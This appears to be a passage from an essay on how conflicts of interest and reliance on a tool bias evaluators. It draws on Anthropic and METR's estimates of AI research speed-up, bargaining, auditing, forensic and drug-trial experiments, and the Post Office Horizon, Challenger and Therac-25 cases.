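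The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), a newsletter, quotes Anthropic's technical account of the model, in which staff estimated that it had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. According to SmarterX, an AI research and education firm, these estimates came from the same sixteen people. Someone can consistently say that a model has doubled her output but couldn't replace a junior researcher, if she still has to manage week-long projects herself. But if the sixteen overestimated their gains, as the developers in METR's first trial did, they may also have overrated the model's abilities, which would have pushed their answers towards "yes".

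A wish to keep the model below the threshold would have biased answers in the other direction. Anthropic had said that if it became less confident about the model's limits, it would have to produce a more comprehensive risk report. A junior researcher may also have had a more personal reason to doubt that software could do her job. Both influences could have affected the same person, and we can't tell from the number of noes which was stronger, or whether either mattered.

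Anthropic could find out more by giving a random half of the staff a neutrally worded version of the survey and comparing the answers. It could also ask staff to predict which of 50 specific assignments the model would complete, then have the model attempt them. People who overrated the model would predict too many successes, and those playing it down would predict too few.

METR reviewed Anthropic's next risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

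*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how close Anthropic's estimate of its AI speed-up was to a factor of two. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up had passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

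In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's strongest internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work also doesn't speed up the company's progress by the same amount, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

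The August wording doesn't look like motivated reasoning in the strict sense. The people who wrote the private report recognised that the true figure might be above two, and they let METR read it. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly stated their best estimate, but the public version left out how uncertain that estimate was. If a wish to stay under the threshold had any influence, it affected what Anthropic published more than what its staff believed, and a better questionnaire would not have prevented that.

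## How far do conflicts of interest bend expert evaluators?

Anthropic's sixteen employees had a stake in the answer to their survey, but METR could not compare them with equally well-informed people who had no stake. Researchers in law, accounting and forensic psychology have made such comparisons by giving people identical files and randomly assigning each person to work for one side. If the two sides' average conclusions differ, at least one side is biased, even if nobody knows the right answer.

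### Learning your side before you read the file

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, studied 94 pairs of students. Each pair read 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a payment. Delay cost them both legal fees. If they never agreed, the driver had to pay the $30,560 that a real judge had awarded after reading the same file. Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the judge's award and earned a dollar if the guess was within $5,000.

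Half of the pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony. The others learned their roles after reading it and guessing the award, just before they began to bargain (Autor, 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 72% settled, compared with 94% of those who learned them late (McAdams, 1998, *Encyclopedia of Law & Economics*).

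All the students had the same money at stake when they bargained, so the difference probably came from how they had read the file. Students who formed a view before they had a side apparently kept to it afterwards. A hospital could apply this by having staff record their verdict on an incident before they learn which product was involved, though nurses would often recognise their own software.

The true effect may be smaller than the original experiment suggested. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less likely, but by much less than in the original. Hippel and Hoeppner's Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect, but they considered the replication a success because the results were in the same direction as the original ones.

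Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, anonymously surveyed 391 students at two leading American law schools after they had argued an insider-trading case in groups of three, with one student acting for the government, one for the defendant and one as judge. Of the government's lawyers, 50% predicted that the government would win, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of the defendant's lawyers. Most students had learned their role no more than 40 minutes earlier. Reminding some students before the survey to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect on the gap between the two sides' predictions, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

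Spamann points out that a gap of 30 percentage points could arise even if 70% of the students were unaffected by their role.

The students had nothing to gain from either answer by the time they made their predictions, so Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". Spamann cites *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2013) on how the bias outlasts the role. The bias may arise because preparing one side's arguments makes them easier to remember. If so, a nurse who helps to prepare the ward's defence could become biased even if she would lose nothing by the software's withdrawal, and promising her temporary staff would not prevent that.

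Listing the weaknesses in one's own case might reduce bias. In Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff's *Creating Convergence* (1997), 98 business students bargained over the same motorcycle accident, and about half of them made such a list first. The motorcyclists' guesses of the award were about $21,800 higher than the drivers' among students who made no list, but only about $4,700 higher among those who did, a gap that could easily have been chance. Only 4% of the pairs with lists failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Students exaggerating on purpose would have had little reason to stop after making a list, so the bias was probably sincere. In an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias had not worked, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

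### Auditors and advisers

Conflicts of interest seem to bias even trained professionals. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large American accounting firm five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. More experienced auditors showed no less bias.

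The auditors had reason to guard against bias, because the title of their consent form mentioned it and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The gap could therefore be wider in ordinary work, where auditors also have real clients to keep. But some may have given the answer they thought an auditor in that position would give.

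Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out what people privately believed, using paid volunteers who were not auditors. Each experiment involved 112 people in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each, all with the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

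| Experiment | Sellers' advisers, private valuation | Buyers' advisers, private valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Varied how advisers were paid | $17.6 million | $9.8 million |
| Varied how well advisers knew their clients | $16.5 million | $11.3 million |

Both gaps are larger than one standard deviation. The advisers could earn a small reward for accuracy and their clients never saw these figures, so the advisers had no obvious reason to distort them. They also misjudged their own bias. In the experiment on pay, the buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the panel's.

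Advisers on a fixed fee were about as biased in private as those who earned more when their client did well. Getting to know the client made no significant difference either. But each combination of side and pay had only about nine advisers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The advisers had also just given their clients a valuation, and may have started from that number when giving their private one. A nurse reviewing an incident alone, who hasn't yet taken a position in public, might be less biased.

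### Experts who thought they knew who had hired them

A forensic psychologist who assesses how dangerous an offender is should give the same answer whoever pays. In real American cases, experts tend to give scores that suit the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that such field studies can't explain why. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, describe two possible explanations. Lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way, or experts may start to favour that side once they are hired.

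In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether being hired by one side was enough to bias 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the deception they used. The experts received free training in two standard scoring tools and returned three weeks later for what they thought was paid work on a large legal case. In a 15-minute talk, a retired lawyer told half of them that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence. All of them then scored the same sex offenders' files. Only four guessed that the case was invented.

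The experts who believed they were working for the prosecution scored the same offenders about three points higher on a psychopathy checklist, on average, than those who believed they were working for the defence. The largest difference in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations, which means the average prosecution expert would give an offender a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts would. When the researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The bias was weaker on the other tool in the experiment, which leaves less to the expert's judgement.

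Because the experts were randomly assigned to sides, lawyers' choice of experts can't explain the gap. The experts may still have deliberately adjusted their scores to please a paying client, since nobody asked them for a second, private score. Later surveys suggest that many were sincere. They accepted that experts could be biased but thought the problem lay with others. Those in the public sector suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. But an expert who had deliberately adjusted a score would be unlikely to admit it.

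This experiment is closer to the ward than the mock lawsuits are, because the experts only had to rate a risk, not argue for anyone. However, the effect doesn't always appear. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how to assess witnesses' credibility. Participants read an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Who had hired them made no significant difference to how credible they found the allegation (p = 0.06). But when they chose the evidence they found most compelling, a larger share of it went against the allegation among those working for the defence than among those working for the alleged victim's lawyer.

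Half of the participants used a structured method, comparing each piece of evidence with three rival explanations. This method had no significant effect on either measure. If incident reviewers behave the same way, a hospital should look at which evidence they selected as well as their verdict.

### When auditors could have known the right answer

In these experiments, nobody's livelihood depended on their answers. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had more to lose. Each industrial plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations risked losing customers.

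In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change these arrangements at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years they assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and sent independent teams to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

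Among the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants responded by polluting less.

Much of the false reporting was probably deliberate. Motivated reasoning biases people most when the evidence is ambiguous, and a chimney measurement leaves little room for interpretation. Some audit firms also worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so they evidently knew how to take accurate readings.

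The trial changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. For the hospital, it matters whether reviewers are mistaken or hiding something, because listing the weaknesses in their own argument may help sincere reviewers but would do little to stop one who already knows the software is unsafe and wants to keep the ward as a client. A second team that re-examines some of the same patients' records could catch both mistakes and concealment.

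### Who pays for a drug trial

Drug companies pay for many of the studies that doctors rely on when deciding whether to use their products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). If 50 out of 100 studies without company sponsorship found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

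Sponsors weren't assigned at random, so something other than bias may explain part of the gap. A company may pay for large trials only when it already has good reason to think a drug works. Stephan Heres and colleagues found a pattern in 2006 that this can't easily explain. They examined company-sponsored trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another, and in 90% of them the reported outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. Different companies' trials therefore gave contradictory answers about which drug was better.

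The Cochrane reviewers found that sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and were more often properly blinded. The bias may come from choices those measures don't capture, such as testing a drug against too low a dose of its rival. A researcher might make that choice cynically, or because she believes the low dose is normal. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, which could reflect honest optimism or marketing.

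Selective publication is harder to attribute to unconscious bias. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US drug regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The regulator had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the result look positive. Someone decided not to publish those 22, though they may have sincerely thought some of the trials were too flawed to publish.

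### Why declaring an interest may not help

The usual remedy is for evaluators to declare their interests so that readers can allow for them. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore objected in 2002 that investors can't tell how much to allow for an auditor's conflict, and that declaring it could make the auditor more biased, according to a summary on the Management And Accounting Web.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested how pay and disclosure affect advice in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), using 147 students and jars of coins. Some students guessed how much money a jar contained after a brief look from a distance. Others saw it up close and advised them. Advisers suggested about $16 on average when they earned more if the guesser was accurate, and about $20 when they earned more if the guess was high. When the guessers were also told about the incentive for high guesses, the advisers suggested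 about $24. The guessers discounted this advice, but by too little, so their guesses were less accurate than without the disclosure.

The advisers may have deliberately raised their figures because they expected the guessers to discount them. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing.

The same researchers found the effect again in experiments published in 2011. Others have found conditions in which disclosure helps. Church and Kuang reported in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when the person receiving the advice could punish the adviser. In experiments by Sah and Loewenstein (2014), advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have had to disclose it.

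Readers may also ignore a disclosure. In a randomised trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) showed some peer reviewers the authors' declarations of interest and withheld them from others. The two groups gave manuscripts almost the same ratings.

If a nurse writes at the top of her incident review that she uses the triage software on every shift, the hospital's board knows that she may be biased but not by how much. She probably couldn't tell them, since the advisers in the valuation experiments greatly underestimated their own bias. Sah and Loewenstein's result suggests that the declaration would be more useful if the hospital asked for it before choosing its reviewers, while she could still decline the review.

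### Is relying on a tool a conflict of interest?

The nurse would not have to declare her shifts on most declaration forms, because they cover money from the supplier and she receives none. But a conflict of interest needn't involve payment. Ishaque (2019), for example, defines it for accountants as a clash between the profession's primary interest and a professional's secondary interests, without limiting those to money.

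There is a simple case for counting reliance as a conflict of interest. The incident review is meant to protect patients, but the nurse also has an interest in keeping software that makes her shifts bearable. If she finds it unsafe and the hospital withdraws it, her shifts get harder. A reviewer who owned shares in the supplier would be in much the same position, and few people would object to calling that a conflict. In the valuation experiments, even advisers on a fixed fee favoured a side, which suggests that people don't need a financial reward to do so.

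Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy, who study bias in health research, opposed extending the term "conflict of interest" to nonfinancial interests in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016). All evaluators have beliefs, experiences and loyalties, which they can't give up the way they could sell shares or refuse a fee. If every such interest counts as a conflict, everyone has one and the term stops being useful. They also feared that a wider definition would draw attention away from financial ties and lead committees to exclude people because of the experience that made them useful. They wanted evaluators to be open about their other interests and committees to include people with a range of views, but thought conflict-of-interest rules were the wrong way to achieve this.

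Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth disagreed in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (2018). They argued that non-financial interests can also distort judgements and harm patients, and that institutions shouldn't ignore them just because they are harder to manage.

Bero and Grundy are persuasive about opinions. In Hemesath and Tepe's experiment, people who disliked AI misread safety figures as readily as people who liked it, so excluding everyone with a strong opinion would leave few reviewers. Dependence on a particular product is different, because many competent people don't have it and an employer can reduce it, for example by guaranteeing temporary staff. One could therefore ask whether the reviewer would lose something from a verdict against the tool that an equally enthusiastic non-user would not. By that test, a nurse who couldn't manage without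 the ward's software has a conflict even if they dislike it, but a nurse who admires AI and works at a hospital with different software doesn't.

The test gives different results for different kinds of user. A salaried nurse earns the same whatever the review finds, and if the software were withdrawn, the main drawback for her would be harder work. But the ward gave up two triage posts after it adopted the software, so withdrawing it might bring those posts back, and a nurse who wanted more colleagues could have reason to judge it harshly. She has an interest in the outcome, but it isn't obvious which finding she would prefer unless someone asks her.

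The hospital's interest is larger and plainly financial. If it withdrew the software, it would have to hire staff and might still owe the supplier for the rest of a three-year contract. A form that covers only income from the supplier would not reveal this, because the hospital pays the supplier. The hospital could also gain from a harsh verdict if a patient sued, because it could blame the product instead of its own staffing. Because the hospital controls what it publishes, it could leave out what it knows to be true, as some drug companies did with their trials.

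Suppose a researcher with no commercial connection to an AI company has used its model to classify 100,000 patient records, and a regulator asks her to review that model's safety. If the company withdrew the model, she might be unable to finish her study and other researchers might be unable to repeat it. Bero and Grundy's argument applies to her general wish for a successful career, which nearly all researchers share, but it applies less well to her need for this model, because the regulator could find someone equally qualified whose work doesn't require it.

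The harder the model would be to replace, the more serious her conflict is. She has little to lose if she could get the same classifications from another model after a week's work, but she may have more at stake than the nurse if five years of published results depend on this one. A declaration of income would not reveal either person's conflict, so the regulator and the hospital would learn more by asking what each would have to do if the tool disappeared next month. AI evaluators who use the models they assess could answer the same question.

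## What happened when organisations investigated systems they relied on?

Experimenters can change what a reviewer stands to lose without changing what she knows, but they can't put a company's future at stake. The British Post Office, NASA and the Canadian manufacturer of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine all had a great deal to lose, and they left unusually full records of how they handled warnings about their own systems. The records sometimes show who knew what at the time, which helps to distinguish motivated reasoning from ignorance and misreporting.

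### The Post Office and Horizon

Around September 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from a supplier that is now part of Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each branch's sales and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office held the postmaster, who ran the branch under contract, liable for the difference. It also prosecuted postmasters and their staff for theft, fraud and false accounting, using Horizon's figures as proof that money had gone missing.

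In the Post Office Horizon case, prosecutors charged about 1,000 people, and courts convicted all but 50 or 60 of them, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people over losses that existed only in the Horizon software. Some of them went to prison. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

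The Post Office and the postmasters were both operators, and neither could trade without Horizon. But when Horizon showed a false shortfall, the postmaster lost money, while the Post Office lost nothing and might even collect money it was not owed. The postmasters complained about Horizon almost from the start. Relying on it did not make them lenient, perhaps because they paid for its errors.

The Post Office considered replacing Horizon, but the scale and cost of the project put it off, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*. It also came to depend on Horizon's good reputation. Each conviction gave the Post Office another reason not to find Horizon's figures unreliable and another of its own decisions to defend, as in escalation of commitment.

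### Bug reports and an internal review

The first warnings about Horizon came before most branches had it. The barrister for the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry said at a hearing that the accountants Ernst & Young had raised serious concerns about the system's data in August 1999 (*11 May 2023*, 2023). Some Fujitsu employees also knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that weren't real.

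When about 555 postmasters sued the Post Office, Mr Justice Fraser examined many of Fujitsu's records of the faults that branches had reported. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019) describes complaints from several postmasters in 2001 about transactions that nobody had entered. Engineers from Royal Mail visited a branch and saw this happen. A Fujitsu investigator had a postmaster leave a screen on overnight and observed activity that looked like someone touching it, with no sign that anyone had. Five months later, Fujitsu closed the report, concluding that user error could explain every case. Fraser rejected that conclusion as self-serving and inferred that there had been a bug.

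This looks like motivated reasoning, because Fujitsu had strong evidence of a fault and gave it very little weight. But a busy support desk might also close a report to clear its backlog, or an employee might write what he thought the company wanted to read.

Other entries are harder to explain as sincere mistakes. In 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that one problem had "been around for years" and affected a number of sites most weeks. Staff sometimes debated whether to tell the Post Office or the postmasters about a fault. In 2014 someone recording a discrepancy of £110,706 worried that the Post Office's falling confidence would hurt Fujitsu's bid to renew a contract. (Fraser found that this fault could not have affected branch accounts.)

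Both sides' experts agreed that the Post Office relied on Fujitsu to find out whether a software bug had caused a shortfall, so its information came from a company with its own interest in the answer.

In July 2010 Channel 4 was planning a news item on the postmasters' claims. In an email to Post Office colleagues, *Challenges as to the Integrity of Horizon*, Burley (2010) recalled a case that the Post Office had settled for £187,500 after an expert showed how Horizon could have caused the error. He wrote that the audit trail could have refuted the expert, but that for some reason the Post Office's own experts had not used it. Unless someone had since checked that trail, he was relying on evidence nobody had looked at.

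Eleven days later Rod Ismay, the head of product and branch accounting, sent the managing director what he called an "objective, internal review". Ismay (2010) concluded that Horizon was robust and that people in the branches had stolen the missing money. He wrote that the system had no "backdoors" through which anyone could change a branch's accounts from outside. But Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions without the postmaster's knowledge. Ismay was also reassured by the Post Office's high success rate in court, which was circular because the courts had relied on Horizon's figures.

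Ismay later told the inquiry that his managers had wanted reasons for assurance, which made the report "one side of the coin" (Payne, 2023). He denied that it was a whitewash but admitted that it had been a chance to discover the problems a decade earlier. Someone asked only for reassuring evidence can write a one-sided report without self-deception, but may still come to believe it, as Spamann's law students apparently did after arguing a case they had just been given.

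Ismay also warned that the Post Office would have to disclose an independent review in court, and that any sign it doubted Horizon would halt its prosecutions and call earlier convictions into question. *The Ismay Report*, a page on the journalist-run website Post Office Scandal, states that the Post Office heeded the warning. A manager could follow this advice whatever he privately thought of the software.

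That September, Fujitsu discovered a bug that could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when they did not. Notes on the bug, now public as the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Receipts/Payments Mismatch issue notes* (2024), list possible effects including a loss of confidence in Horizon, damage to court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data, and "ammunition" for branches that wanted to blame Horizon in future. Whoever wrote the list clearly understood why the bug mattered to the prosecutions, but might still have thought it minor and feared that others would exaggerate it.

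### What the outside investigators found

In 2012, after talks with a member of parliament and campaigning postmasters, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight. In its *Interim Report into alleged problems with the Horizon system*, dated July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the Horizon software. But the report covered only four of the 29 issues the firm had written up. The Post Office had been slow to produce documents, and it sometimes answered complaints by explaining how its controls should work, without showing what had happened.

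The Post Office told the investigators about two bugs that had affected 76 branches. One had produced false figures in 2011, and the Post Office seems to have asked some branches to pay incorrect amounts as a result. The bug reappeared a year later, when a postmaster reported an unexplained shortfall. The Post Office could not find the cause and wrote off the money. Fujitsu identified the bug only in 2013.

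Second Sight also pointed out that, under the postmasters' contract, the Post Office's investigation division did not look into matters unless it suspected a crime. A postmaster with an unexplained shortfall could therefore get the investigators' attention only as a suspect. Under that rule, even investigators with no wish to protect Horizon would often have concluded that postmasters had stolen money, and would rarely have found bugs.

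Second Sight's reasoning was sometimes too reassuring. More than 11,800 branches heard about the investigation, but only 14 more cases resulted. The firm inferred that the vast majority of postmasters were reasonably happy with Horizon. But many of the people Horizon had harmed no longer had a branch, and others may have paid small shortfalls without suspecting the software. Even reviewers who don't depend on a system can wrongly infer from a lack of complaints that it has no faults. The Post Office ended Second Sight's work in March 2015, and the firm's final report the next month was more critical of Horizon.

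In July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a blogger's claims about Horizon. A senior manager called for an urgent review, but later the same day asked colleagues to "stand down". The Post Office blacked out the explanation in the copy it gave the court, and Fraser could think of no justifiable reason for calling off the review. The postmasters had begun their lawsuit that April, so the Post Office may have called it off out of legal caution.

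Later that month the Post Office's solicitors told the postmasters that investigations had consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty in the branches. Yet in July the board had also approved a strategy that described the company's IT as "not fit for purpose". That criticism was about the company's IT in general, including its cost, so it doesn't prove the board thought Horizon's accounts were wrong.

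Fraser's judgment of December 2019 went almost entirely against the Post Office. He found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that the robustness of its successor, used until 2017, was questionable. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with a lasting effect on branch accounts. *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2019), written for the Post Office, identified one positive finding, that the current version was relatively robust. The Inquiry has since heard evidence that casts some doubt on that finding.

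### Could the Post Office have believed it?

During the trial, the Post Office's barrister suggested that a postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a bug. Fraser disagreed, but an honest manager could have reached a similar view by asking how often Horizon failed overall, when the relevant question was what share of unexplained shortfalls it caused.

Horizon handled over six million transactions a day. If one in ten million had produced a false shortfall, there would have been about 220 a year, and nearly everyone would have found the system reliable. Suppose theft and human error caused another 440 unexplained shortfalls each year. Then

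chance that Horizon caused a given shortfall = 220 ÷ (220 + 440) = 1 in 3

The error rate and the figure of 440 are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any rare fault. A one-in-three chance that the software was to blame should be more than enough to prevent a conviction.

Judges made a similar assumption. A blog post from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, *the use of the word robust* (2019), notes that judges and the Law Commission view software as reliable, while software licences warn customers to expect errors. Judges had no stake in Horizon, so motivated reasoning can't explain why they trusted it.

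The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found in 2025 that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that the first version of Horizon could produce false data. Employees who knew and said otherwise were misreporting, but those who only should have known may have been misled by Fujitsu, avoided asking, or explained away what they heard. The inquiry found that some employees of both the Post Office and Fujitsu knew that the 2010 version could produce false data.

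The evidence behind these findings will appear in later volumes. In July, Williams (2026) announced in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he would publish the remaining five volumes together, after the people he criticises had been given a chance to respond. In mid-November the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website still listed only the first volume. The police are waiting for the full report before recommending any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

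Ismay's review is, for now, the strongest candidate for motivated reasoning at the Post Office, because he gave his own managers the same confident answer that the Post Office gave everyone else. Fujitsu's internal records often contradicted its public position, which suggests it was hiding what some of its staff knew. The decision to stop the 2016 investigation could reflect motivated reasoning, concealment or legal advice.

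### Challenger and the space shuttle

NASA depended on the space shuttle to send people into space, and on regular launches to keep its government funding. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, past rubber seals called O-rings. Gas had also damaged O-rings on earlier flights, which gave NASA years of warning.

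The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of a loss by then would have been 1 in 4,000 on the managers' estimate and about 22% on the engineers'. The shuttle flew 135 missions in total, two of which killed everyone on board.

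Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's liquid-fuelled main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

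Feynman checked these figures against the engines' record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so that would be one failure in 500 engine-missions, not counting known problems that NASA had not solved.

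The independent engineer had the least to lose and gave the highest estimate, as one would expect if dependence makes people optimistic. But the Marshall engineers also worked for NASA, and their estimate of the chance of failure was over 300 times their managers' estimate. They knew the engines better, which may explain the gap. The highest estimate is also not necessarily the most accurate. No main engine destroyed a shuttle in 135 missions. If the true chance had been 2 in 100 on every mission, the probability of that record would have been only about 7%. However, NASA improved the engines after 1986, and a mission could fail without the shuttle being lost.

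Managers used earlier O-ring damage as evidence that the rings were safe. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out damage three times worse on the next one.

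Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' confidence but did not choose between them. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure government funds, or they may have sincerely believed their figure, which would mean they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed another explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, but concluded from NASA's records that they had mostly followed the rules. She called what happened the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept departures from the original standard because earlier ones caused no disaster. Each time an O-ring eroded, engineers analysed the damage, found reasons to think it tolerable, and formally recorded it as an acceptable risk. They then judged the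 next flight against the last one as well as the original design. If engineers accepted 10% more damage on each flight than on the one before, they would be accepting nearly twice as much after seven flights.

Vaughan's account explains why engineers, including some who later tried to stop the launch, accepted the erosion for years. Motive better explains the decision made the night before the accident. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the unusual cold because the worst leak had occurred on an earlier cold-weather flight. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers then reversed the advice over their engineers' protests. The Rogers Commission concluded that they had done so to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan thought that the NASA managers were applying the usual standard of proof, which the engineers' incomplete temperature data did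 not meet. But reviewers who wanted to launch would also have been more likely to demand that much proof of danger.

The two explanations are compatible. Feynman himself thought that NASA had relaxed its criteria, often with arguments that seemed logical, so that it could certify flights in time. A tight schedule could give people a reason to want each small concession, and the previous concession could make it look reasonable.

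Feynman found no such decline in how NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new program as a customer would, taking what he called an "adversary attitude" to the developers. The group had found only about six unexpected errors, and NASA treated each as very serious. The checkers worked within the same programme and under the same pressure for launches, so depending on the shuttle didn't inevitably lower standards. But software is also easier to test, because engineers can run a program in a simulator repeatedly without risking an engine or a crew. Some managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because the software had such a good record.

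### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays required a far more powerful electron beam, so the machine had to move the right equipment into place before firing. Earlier models had mechanical and electrical safeguards against mistakes, but for the Therac-25 the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied largely on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died from their injuries.

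*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reconstructs the accidents. After the first accident, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers replied that it could not. After the second, in Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch. It redesigned the part and, without ever having confirmed the cause, claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

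In early 1986 a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked AECL whether the machine could have burned a patient. AECL had investigated the Ontario accident only months before, but it replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the burn, and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital kept using the machine, and a second patient there received an overdose a year later.

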